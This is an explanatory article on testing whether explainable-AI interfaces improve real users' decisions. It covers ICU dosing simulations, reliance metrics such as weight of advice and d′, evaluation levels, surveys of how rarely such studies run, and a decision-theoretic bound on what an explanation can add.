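# Testing whether AI explanation interfaces improve users' decisions in real work

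## What is an explanation interface, and what does validating one mean?

An explanation interface is the part of an AI system's display that gives the user reasons for an output. A hospital system that recommends a drug dose may list the measurements that most affected its calculation, and a fraud-detection system may show which details of a purchase raised its risk score. The research field that develops such displays is called explainable AI, or XAI. Organisations add explanation interfaces to win users' trust, to find faults in the model or to meet legal duties. The hoped-for safety benefit is that a doctor, fraud analyst or caseworker who can see why the system gave an answer will notice more often when the answer is wrong. Validating an explanation interface means testing whether this happens with its end users, in conditions close to their real work.

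### One dose recommendation, several kinds of reason

A doctor treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in an intensive care unit (ICU) must decide how much intravenous fluid and how much vasopressor to give over the next hour. A vasopressor is a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either treatment can kill the patient. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) staged this situation in a hospital simulation suite, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. Each doctor examined the patient, told the nurse which doses to give, and then saw a large screen showing the AI's recommended doses and four explanations side by side. The doctor could then keep or change the original doses. The researchers invented the AI and its recommendations, some of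 them deliberately dangerous, but modelled the explanations on kinds that real systems produce.

One explanation listed the five pieces of patient data that had contributed most to the recommendation. This is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input contributed to the output. Feature attribution is the most common kind of explanation in practice. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that 71% had used it, across 16 different techniques.

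Such a list can explain less than it seems to. An earlier experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), used a real system, the AI Clinician, which sorts patients into 750 groups and attaches recommended doses to each. Its explanation ranked the inputs by how close the patient's values were to the group's average. A doctor could see from this why the system put the patient in the group, but not why patients in that group should get that dose.

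Another part of the simulation screen explained the recommendation by similar cases, showing the three cases in the training data that had most influenced it. Such explanations can also be written as text, like the messages for a fictional insulin adviser in *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021). The user reads that it is 8 degrees today and the system advises a lower dose, that the same advice proved right yesterday at 7 degrees, and that a normal dose was right two months ago at 31 degrees.

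The screen also showed how the AI predicted the patient's short-term risk of death would change with different doses. This differs from a counterfactual explanation in the usual sense, which states the smallest change to the patient's data that would have produced different advice. For the ICU doctor, such an explanation might read, "If the patient's blood pressure had been slightly higher, the system would have recommended less vasopressor."

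The last item on the screen was a plain-language sentence about how much better the system rated its recommended dose than the alternatives. This is a simple written rationale that puts a number from the model into words. Language models now write much freer rationales for their own answers.

The simulation did not include rules, the remaining common kind of explanation. Rules put the model's behaviour into IF-THEN form. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, gives this example: if blood sugar is high and the person is overweight, then the estimated diabetes risk is over 80%. Such rules describe the model as a whole, whereas the insulin adviser gave rules for one decision at a time: below 10 degrees it advised a lower dose, and above 30 degrees it would have advised a normal one. That explanation is both a rule and a counterfactual, so the kinds overlap in practice.

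### Five claims that people run together

Someone who calls the dose screen a good explanation could mean at least five things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The explanation matches the model | Tests on the model itself, such as altering the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the recommendation moves |
| Doctors like it | Their ratings of how useful, clear or satisfying it is |
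| Doctors understand the model better | A quiz: predict what the system will advise for a new patient, or name the measurement that decided the advice |
| Doctors decide better | A comparison of the doses they choose with the explanation and with the bare recommendation, judged against a defensible standard |
| Fewer patients come to harm | The same comparison in real work, counting injuries and deaths, or at least weighting each error by the damage it does |

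Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and the model, and even this is hard to define. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that the standard tests (randomising the model, disturbing its inputs, retraining it) capture different properties, so a method can pass one and fail another. Doctors may dislike even an explanation that passes them all. Several of the 86 ICU doctors in the 2023 experiment commented that the inputs on the AI Clinician's list did not seem physiologically plausible. Such a system is appealing partly because it finds patterns doctors miss, and a faithful explanation of an unfamiliar pattern will sometimes look wrong to an expert.

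Users may also like explanations that mislead them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations that language models write for their own answers, warns that a convincing explanation can hide what actually drove the answer. It cites experiments in which people found these explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

Van der Waa and colleagues used their insulin adviser to test whether people who feel helped by an explanation understand the system better. They gave 45 volunteers rules, similar cases or no explanation in 18 practice situations, then asked them to predict the system's advice in 30 new ones and name the factor behind it. People who had seen rules felt that they understood the system better and named the deciding factor more often, but they were no better at predicting the advice. Across all the volunteers, felt understanding and correct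 prediction were practically uncorrelated (r = −0.007).

A second experiment, with 45 other volunteers, tested decisions. This time the adviser was right only two thirds of the time, which the volunteers learned from feedback during practice. Those who saw either kind of explanation followed the advice more often than those who saw none, including when it was wrong. Their share of correct decisions was not significantly higher, even though the rules had taught people something about the system in the first experiment. The second experiment could have missed a modest benefit, because the groups had only about fifteen people each and the volunteers were healthy people imagining that they had diabetes.

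Finally, better decisions may not mean less harm, because a count of correct decisions treats all errors alike. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* to an earlier study of fraud analysts, which measured accuracy without accounting for the value of each purchase or the different costs of passing a fraud and blocking an honest customer. An explanation could raise accuracy on small purchases while analysts still missed the large frauds. In intensive care, even counting correct decisions is difficult, because there is no agreed correct dose for treating sepsis. The researchers who ran the intensive-care simulation classed only extreme overdoses and underdoses as unsafe, and doctors in a pilot agreed with 93% of their safe and unsafe labels. Harm also depends on what happens after the decision, such as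 whether a colleague catches an overdose before it reaches the patient.

The later claims can be true even if the earlier ones are false. Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that faithfulness may be unnecessary when users only want to know whether to rely on a particular output. A screen that made doctors stop and recheck their doses could prevent overdoses even if it misdescribed the model, though a plain warning might work just as well.

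### Following advice and rejecting it

The case for explanations as a safety measure depends on a sequence of events that Nagendran and colleagues describe. A doctor receives an unsafe recommendation and sees the explanation for it. The doctor rejects the advice after noticing something wrong with the explanation, or after finding no special circumstance in it that would justify the unusual dose. This process fails if the doctor takes the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice is sound.

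Researchers use three terms to describe how people respond to AI advice. Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, as when the doctor adopts a dangerous vasopressor dose because the screen recommended it. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes all three from trust. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something a person does, so a doctor may distrust a system and still have to use it.

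Measuring only how often people rely on an AI does not show whether it improves their decisions. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a companion paper on the ICU simulation, reports that doctors changed a dose in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing what the AI suggested. Whether that was good for the patients depends on how many of the changes followed sound advice and how many followed dangerous advice. Measuring only one kind of error is also inadequate, because an interface that led doctors to reject all advice would eliminate overreliance but be useless. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore treats reliance as appropriate only if people both use the advice when it helps and reject it when it does not.

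Researchers also disagree about what "appropriate reliance" means. Some count the share of cases in which a person followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice. Others, as Raees and Papangelis note, require that the person can tell correct advice from wrong and acts on the difference. Explanations can improve reliance under the first definition without improving it under the second. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the share of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, because people followed correct advice more often. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without (40.0%), so the explanations did not measurably help them spot bad advice. Several formulas exist for turning these definitions into scores, and they differ in the same way.

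### Three levels of evaluation

Much of the vocabulary for testing explanations comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* by Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017). They complained that evaluation in the field largely relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation that differ in how closely the test resembles the real situation.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal property, such as how few inputs an explanation mentions, as a proxy for the explanation's quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had already shown that the type of model was understandable. Human-grounded evaluation uses people on a simplified task, often laypeople, because they are cheaper and easier to find than specialists. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's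 output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to change. In application-grounded evaluation, people who know the work carry out the real task. To test a system meant to help doctors diagnose patients, for example, researchers have doctors diagnose patients and measure whether the doctors catch more errors or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted a demanding baseline here, which was how much an explanation from another human would help.

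The level of a test limits which of the five claims it can support. A functionally grounded test can show that an explanation matches the model, but it provides no direct evidence about users. A human-grounded test can measure liking, understanding and decisions in a simplified version of the job. Van der Waa and colleagues place their insulin study at this level and warn against applying its results to a real system that advises patients.

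The ICU experiments rank higher, but not at the top. Real ICU doctors took part, and the cases in the 2023 experiment came from real patients' records, but the doctors worked at a computer and could not watch a patient respond to a dose. These experiments still fit Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, which allows experts to do a shortened or partial task. Amarasinghe and colleagues ask for the real task with measures that reflect its goals, real data from the place of use, the real users, and a design that can isolate the explanation's effect. Their stricter standard is better for questions of safety, because simplified tasks can give misleading results. They cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at forward simulation did not predict whether explanations helped people with an actual decision.

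### How rarely anyone tests explanations on people

The best-known count comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Working with a librarian, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large database of research literature. A narrower search left 253 that seemed to involve people. The team read those, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, reported some kind of human study.

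The figure depends heavily on the second search, which covered only titles and abstracts. It required "human", "user" or a close variant just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The search terms did not include "user study" or "participants". The search also excluded any paper with "survey" in its title, which could remove surveys of users as well as surveys of the literature. It missed both ICU experiments because their abstracts refer to physicians, doctors and clinicians and never use the required word pairs. It did find the insulin study, which was done on volunteers without diabetes, because the abstract mentions "user evaluations".

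So the share is at least 0.7%. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the total also includes some papers that need no user study, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, but they point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

A newer count by a different method is slightly higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found user studies in 11% of the papers and claims to have tested faithfulness in 56%. The model's answers agreed with the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of only 25. The count leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. For mainstream machine learning, about one paper in ten is probably the more realistic figure.

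Many of the existing studies are weak evidence about real work. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, many recruited college students, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable. Studies that measure behaviour more carefully still tend to recruit novices, as did 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

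## How is a better decision measured?

To find out whether an explanation improved a decision, an experimenter needs to know what the user decided, whether the AI's advice was right and, ideally, what the user would have decided without the AI. Whether the experimenter can learn that unaided decision depends on when the user sees the advice.

### Deciding before the advice or with it

In a concurrent protocol, the user sees the case, the advice and the explanation together and gives one answer. In an answer-first protocol, the user decides alone, then sees the advice and may revise the decision. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, list other names for these protocols, including AI-first and human-first. The intensive-care simulation was answer-first, because the doctors chose their doses before seeing the AI's.

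Only the answer-first protocol shows whether a particular user changed their mind. If a radiologist reports a tumour that the AI flagged, she may have relied on the flag or may have found the tumour without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that it matters ethically whether the AI's advice led a doctor to a wrong diagnosis or the doctor would have got it wrong alone. A concurrent experiment cannot distinguish these cases for an individual user, but it can measure an explanation's average effect if the experimenter randomly assigns users to see the advice with or without the explanation.

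Asking users to answer before they see the AI's output has a drawback, because they tend to stick to their first answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's estimates from the start, and the other eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the group that saw its estimates from the start marked the finding present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the answer-first group. The answer-first group revised only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

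Requiring users to answer before they see the AI's advice seems to reduce overreliance and increase underreliance. On the findings with the most dependable answers, radiologists who answered first were more accurate than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). The study had so few radiologists that both differences could be due to chance. Whether answering first reduces overreliance may also depend on the explanation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who answered first and then saw why the AI's choice was better than theirs followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw an ordinary explanation from the start.

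An answer-first experiment therefore tests an explanation combined with a requirement that users give their own answer first. If a hospital plans to show the advice immediately, such an experiment may underestimate how often its doctors will follow the AI, both when it is right and when it is wrong. No single protocol suits every workplace. In the four medical studies that Cabitza and Campagner's team report, showing doctors the advice immediately worked best for reading electrocardiograms. For X-rays, MRI scans and endoscopy, the best results came from hiding the advice from the first doctor and bringing in a second doctor whenever the first disagreed with the AI.

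### The formulas

The simplest measures are two error rates, which *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines in the usual way:

overreliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

underreliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Published figures under these names are not always comparable. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis divide both by the number of cases where the user first disagreed with the AI, which can give a very different percentage for the same behaviour.

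With numerical decisions, such as doses, users can follow advice part of the way. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Weight of advice is the change in a person's answer after seeing advice, divided by the difference between the advice and their initial answer. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down.) It is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully. A doctor who planned to give 200 ml of fluid, saw a recommendation of 400 ml and settled on 300 ml has a weight of advice of 0.5. The measure needs an initial answer, so it works only with an answer-first protocol, and it is undefined when the advice equals that answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, dropped such cases and found a mean of 0.51. That figure measures only how far the experts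 moved toward the AI's advice. To learn whether they moved in the right direction, a researcher has to average the results for good and bad advice separately.

None of these measures separates two reasons why a user might follow more right advice: the user may have become better at recognising it, or may simply be following more advice of every kind. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise, provides a measure of the first ability, called d′ ("d-prime"):

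d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of right advice that users follow, and F is the share of wrong advice they follow. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The theory assumes that each piece of advice gives the user an impression of how sound it is, and that the user follows the advice if this impression passes some threshold. d′ is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make. If d′ is zero, the user cannot tell right advice from wrong. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, researchers adjust extreme rates slightly. For example, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds half a case to the number followed and one case to the total.

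The last measure takes account of what mistakes cost:

cost-weighted error = (cost of following wrong advice × number of times) + (cost of rejecting right advice × number of times)

If costs differ from case to case, the researcher adds up the cost of each case, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did for fraud analysts with a measure called percent dollar regret.

### More accurate and more dangerous

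These measures can give very different results for the same explanation. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, so rejecting its advice on the other 100 gives the right answer. Without explanations, users follow 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 90% and 60%. If following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, explanations raise accuracy from 78% to 85% but increase total harm by about 19%.

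| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 720 | 810 |
| Right advice rejected | 180 | 90 |
| Wrong advice followed | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 60 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 85% |
| Total cost | 580 | 690 |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.03 |

Accuracy rises by seven points because users reject 90 fewer pieces of correct advice and accept only 20 more pieces of wrong advice. But the 20 acceptances add 200 units of loss and the 90 avoided rejections remove only 90, so the total loss rises from 580 to 690. Users now accept more advice but are no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, since d′ goes from 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 to 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03.

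Whether this trade is worth making depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example, the explanations are a net benefit if following wrong advice does less than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) makes the general point that the best threshold for a decision depends on the harms and benefits of its outcomes. Greater compliance can therefore be an improvement, but an organisation that wants it could tell users how accurate the AI is instead of building an explanation interface.

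Accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong in the test. If the AI in the example were right on only 600 cases and users followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the explanations would lower accuracy from 72% to 70%. The values of d′ would be the same as before. A researcher who adds AI errors to a test to have enough of them to study can therefore reverse the accuracy result.

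Accuracy is also misleading when problems are rare. In the veterinary experiment, only 7% of the possible findings were present. A radiologist who marked every finding absent would have scored 93%, higher than either group did with the AI's help (91% and 90%).

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* is a real example of compliance without discernment. In a concurrent protocol, 240 people judged whether asking prices were reasonable with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the technical details. These participants followed more of the right advice (74.7% against 69.8%) but also more of the wrong advice (64.2% against 58.1%). Those rates give almost the same d′, the measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, with the extra information (0.30) as without it (0.31).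 Accuracy was about two points higher with the extra information, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The written explanations in the same experiment look slightly better by this measure, with a d′ of about 0.35 compared with 0.27. But the researchers could not distinguish the explanations' effect from a uniform rise in agreement with the AI. Average accuracy was between 62% and 67% in all four display versions, so participants would have been more accurate if they had always copied the AI.

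Users can get a high d′ in a concurrent experiment without being able to judge advice. Someone who answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly alone, and never looks at the AI's advice, will typically agree with 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.68. Comparing groups that differ only in the explanation largely solves this problem, because their members are equally skilled on average.

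Another solution is to count only the cases in which the user and the AI disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. On average, people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. These averages correspond to a d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, of about 0.43, with a strong tendency to reject advice of either kind. The datasets that also tested explanations showed no clear overall rise in d′.

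### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for studies published since 2018 and kept 22 that measured appropriate reliance objectively, from people's decisions. They found three competing views of what should count as appropriate reliance, which they label traditional, appropriateness and dominance. Ten studies took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

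The traditional view compares the final decision with the advice. Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice are appropriate, whatever the user thought beforehand.

Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view, which counts only cases where either the user's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. It produces two scores. Relative AI reliance is how often users switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. The 34% and 80% in Berger and colleagues' analysis are scores of this kind.

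The dominance view, from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), separates the AI's harmful influence on the user (automation bias) from its helpful influence (algorithm appreciation).

The views give different verdicts on the same sequence of events:

| User's first answer | AI's advice | User's final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
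|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | No verdict | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No verdict | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No verdict | Beneficial reliance |

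Suppose a fraud system gives wrong advice on 100 purchases. On 60 of them, the analyst makes the same mistake before seeing the advice and sticks with it. On the other 40, the analyst is right at first but switches to the AI's wrong answer 4 times. Under the traditional view, overreliance is 64%. The appropriateness view ignores the 60 shared mistakes and gives a relative self-reliance of 90%, which makes the same decisions look much better. The dominance view separates the 4 mistakes the AI caused from the 60 it confirmed.

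For judging safety, the total of 64 bad decisions is the most important figure, because a missed fraud costs the same whoever made the mistake first. An explanation might also improve safety by revealing a flaw in the AI's reasoning that the analyst shares, leading the analyst to correct both, but the appropriateness scores leave out such cases. These scores are more useful for finding out why the total changed.

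In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare users with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and measure how far users' scores fall short of the best achievable score. They object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. If an AI is right 90% of the time and users have no way to spot its errors, they get the most right answers by following it every time, yet the usual definition counts the remaining 10% as overreliance. Guo and colleagues' measure is fairer to users, but a safety evaluation still has to count blameless decisions to follow wrong advice, because they can injure patients.

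The 22 studies provide limited evidence about real work under any of these definitions. Twenty of them recruited novices, and seven used simulated AI systems. Twenty used an answer-first protocol, at least in part. As a result, much of what researchers know about appropriate reliance comes from people who had already given their own answer before seeing the AI's advice.

### When nobody knows the right answer

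All these measures except the weight of advice require a right answer for each case. When there is no definitive test, researchers often ask a panel of experts. Three automotive experts set the answers in the used-car experiment, without seeing the AI's advice or the sales website's own price rating. Hiding the advice from the panel is essential, because experts who see it may lean towards it and make the AI look more accurate than it is.

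A panel's majority can hide a lot of disagreement. For the veterinary experiment, 10 to 13 radiologists independently labelled each X-ray, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them marked it. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because Fogliato and colleagues deliberately chose difficult images. Under this rule, a radiologist who accepts an AI finding that five of eleven experts marked is counted as "overrelying" on the AI. Fogliato and colleagues therefore also reported results for the findings on which they expected experts to disagree least. Even a unanimous panel can be wrong. If an AI detects patterns that doctors miss, a panel of doctors may mark some of its best advice as errors.

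Some decisions have no single correct answer for a panel to identify. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that this may be true of personal and moral questions, and Raees and Papangelis say the same of much of what generative AI produces. Researchers can still measure the AI's influence in such cases. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), for example, studied how people's rankings changed after they saw an AI's ranking, in a setting with several defensible answers. Such a change shows that the AI persuaded people, which may be good or bad for them.

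Experts who cannot agree on the best answer may still agree on which answers are unacceptable. In the intensive-care simulation, for example, researchers labelled only extreme doses as unsafe. An evaluation of a caseworker's tool could likewise count decisions that break the law or leave a child in known danger, without scoring the choice among reasonable options.

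## How much could an explanation improve a decision at best?

If an explanation interface raises the share of correct decisions by two percentage points, that could be nearly all the improvement the task allows or only a small part of it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025; revised for publication in 2026) proposes a way to find out which. It uses decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, and treats an explanation as information whose value is the improvement in decisions it makes possible.

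### A biopsy decision in numbers

Their running example is a doctor deciding whether a patient should have a biopsy. To define such a decision task, a researcher specifies four things:

- the actions: biopsy or no biopsy
- the states: the disease is present or absent, and the doctor does not know which
- the utility: a score for each combination of action and state
- the prior: the probability of disease before the doctor learns anything about this patient

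Suppose 30% of patients have a disease, and a biopsy that finds it scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5 whether or not the patient is ill. A doctor who knows nothing else does best by biopsying nobody, which scores 0.50 on average, compared with 0.30 for biopsying everyone. A doctor who knew which patients had the disease would biopsy only them and score 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

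Real information falls between these extremes. Suppose that, according to their records, 40% of the patients are high risk and the rest are low risk. If 60% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group have the disease, the best policy is to biopsy only the high-risk group. This policy scores 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54.

| What the doctor knows | Best policy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
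| Only that 30% of patients are diseased | Biopsy nobody | 0.50 |
| Each patient's risk group | Biopsy the high-risk group | 0.54 |
| Who has the disease | Biopsy the diseased | 0.65 |

In general terms, with V for the information, a for the action and s for the state:

baseline = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

benchmark R(V) = E over V of { max over a of E[u(a, s) | V] }

value of information = benchmark − baseline

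E is the average and u is the utility. The benchmark is the score of an ideal agent who knows the true probabilities, updates them correctly on seeing V, and always takes the action with the highest expected score. Nobody with the same information can do better on average. In the example, the risk groups are worth 0.04.

Information has value only if it changes what someone does. If skipping the biopsy scored 0.65, even a 60% chance of disease would not justify a biopsy, so the risk groups would have no value. If skipping it scored 0.2, because the hospital considered missed disease much worse than a needless biopsy, the best policy without the risk groups would be to biopsy everyone, which would score 0.30. Using the risk groups would raise the score to 0.36.

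### Three values of an explanation

The theoretic value of explanation, one of three quantities that Guo and colleagues define, is the benchmark with all the information about the case, minus the baseline. If the risk groups are all that can be learned from the records, this value is 0.04. It is the same for every explanation method. Hullman's *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* describes the upper bound as a property of the task.

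The human-complementary value is the part of this potential improvement that people's decisions do not already capture. To estimate it, researchers collect decisions made without the explanation, calculate how well an ideal agent would score if it saw only those decisions, and subtract that score from the benchmark. Suppose doctors biopsy a random half of the high-risk patients and no one else. They score 0.52, and an ideal agent that saw only their decisions could do no better. Subtracting 0.52 from the benchmark of 0.54 gives a human-complementary value of 0.02.

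The behavioural value is the average score of people who see the explanation minus the average score of people who do not, ideally with people randomly assigned to the two groups. If the explanation led the doctors to biopsy three quarters of the high-risk patients, they would score 0.53, and the behavioural value would be 0.01, half of the possible improvement.

The second quantity matters because an AI can be very accurate and still add little to what doctors already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise notes that a better score on a standard test suggests that an AI's output is worth more by itself, but that the value of AI assistance depends on what the AI and the human know together. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses a similar measure, which can also show how much human decisions would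 add to the AI's.

The strict limit on the improvement is the benchmark minus the score people get now. The improvement can exceed the human-complementary value. For example, doctors who biopsied exactly the wrong patients would have a human-complementary value of zero, because an ideal agent could reverse their decisions, but an explanation might still help them a great deal.

Guo and colleagues also separate what an explanation conveys by itself from what it might help a person find in the case. They tested this on hospital records and chest X-rays, with the same score of 0.5 for no biopsy. Ideal use of the case information would have raised the score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. Explanations that showed a similar past case conveyed more by themselves than two common kinds of feature attribution, but all of them conveyed far less than 0.12, so a doctor would still have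 had to get most of the useful information from the X-ray. This demonstration of the method provides little evidence about real doctors, because the "human" decisions came from a rule applied to radiology reports.

### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing from an explanation

The central theoretical result, Proposition 1, is that an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

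X is the information about the case, Ŷ is the AI's prediction and Z is the explanation. Software computes the explanation from the model's inputs and its prediction by a fixed procedure. An ideal agent who already has both could compute the explanation too, so seeing it does not change the agent's probabilities, choice or score. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing information cannot make it more valuable to an ideal user. By the same reasoning, the prediction also adds nothing if X includes everything the model used.

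Real doctors benefit from good predictions because they cannot extract everything an X-ray contains. Expecting an explanation to help assumes a similar shortcoming, and Guo and colleagues describe how an explanation might make up for it. Some people perceive the case imprecisely, and may find a list of important measurements easier to use than the full record. Others understand the case but choose badly under time pressure. They may do better if the explanation helps them judge whether the AI is right, for example by letting them compare the measurements it relied on with those they would have used. But a user who knows nothing about how the measurements, the predictions and the disease are related has no basis for that comparison, and needs a direct statement, such as the probability that the AI is correct.

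Proposition 1 applies only when the user has all the model's inputs. Suppose a fraud analyst sees the purchase but not the device history the model used. An explanation that lists "first purchase from this device" gives the analyst a new fact, which would help even an ideal reasoner. A plain display of the device history might help just as much, so a fair trial would show the comparison group that history. The proposition also does not cover a rationale that adds information from outside the model's inputs, such as an old scan the system fetched from another hospital.

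The ideal agent also knows how often each pattern of inputs goes with disease, which no real user does. The economics paper *explaining models* shows that when users don't know how the outcome depends on the inputs, whether an explanation can help them depends on their goal. It can't help users who care only about the worst case, because any explanation simple enough to understand is consistent with too many possible models.

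Finally, the framework ignores the money and effort needed to get information. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses a rational decision-maker who must spend money or effort to investigate further after seeing AI advice. Making the advice easier to interpret can lead this person to investigate less and make worse decisions, even though the saved effort makes the change worthwhile for them. In a hospital, the patient would bear the consequences of the doctor's worse decision. A trial of an explanation should therefore track whether users order fewer tests or open fewer records, as well as what they decide.

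### Gains available and gains achieved in two experiments

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which online workers judged short texts with an AI's help. In the first, Lai and Tan (2018, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*) asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half were fake, and people working alone did no better than chance (51%). The AI was right 87% of the time. People who saw only its answer scored 61.9%. Others saw its answer along with a heatmap of the ten words that mattered most to the model, two similar reviews, or ten words highlighted at random.

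The second study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), included two tasks in which people judged whether reviews of books or beers were positive or negative. The AI was 84% accurate, about the same as people working alone. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Each of the other groups also saw one of four explanations: highlighted words supporting that answer, highlighted words for both answers, a version that showed both sides only when the AI was unsure, or phrases a human had picked for the same purpose.

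| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random highlights | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | between 0 and +1 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | between −2 and 0 |

For the hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues estimate that decisions made without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Their rounded figures imply that an ideal reader could have been right nearly every time, which would leave about 40 points to gain. An ideal reader could at least match the AI's 87% accuracy by always copying it, so a more cautious estimate is 25 points. The heatmap therefore achieved between a quarter and two fifths of the possible gain.

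The heatmap probably did not improve scores by helping people read the reviews, since random highlights, which cannot direct a reader to the evidence, produced most of the same improvement. Lai and Tan found that both kinds of highlighting made people follow the AI more often, and following an AI that is right 87% of the time raises the score of anyone who does worse alone.

The explanations barely improved people's decisions on the book and beer reviews, and explaining both answers slightly lowered accuracy on the beer reviews. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted this. With one exception among the book reviews, the explanations by themselves added almost no information to what people's decisions already contained.

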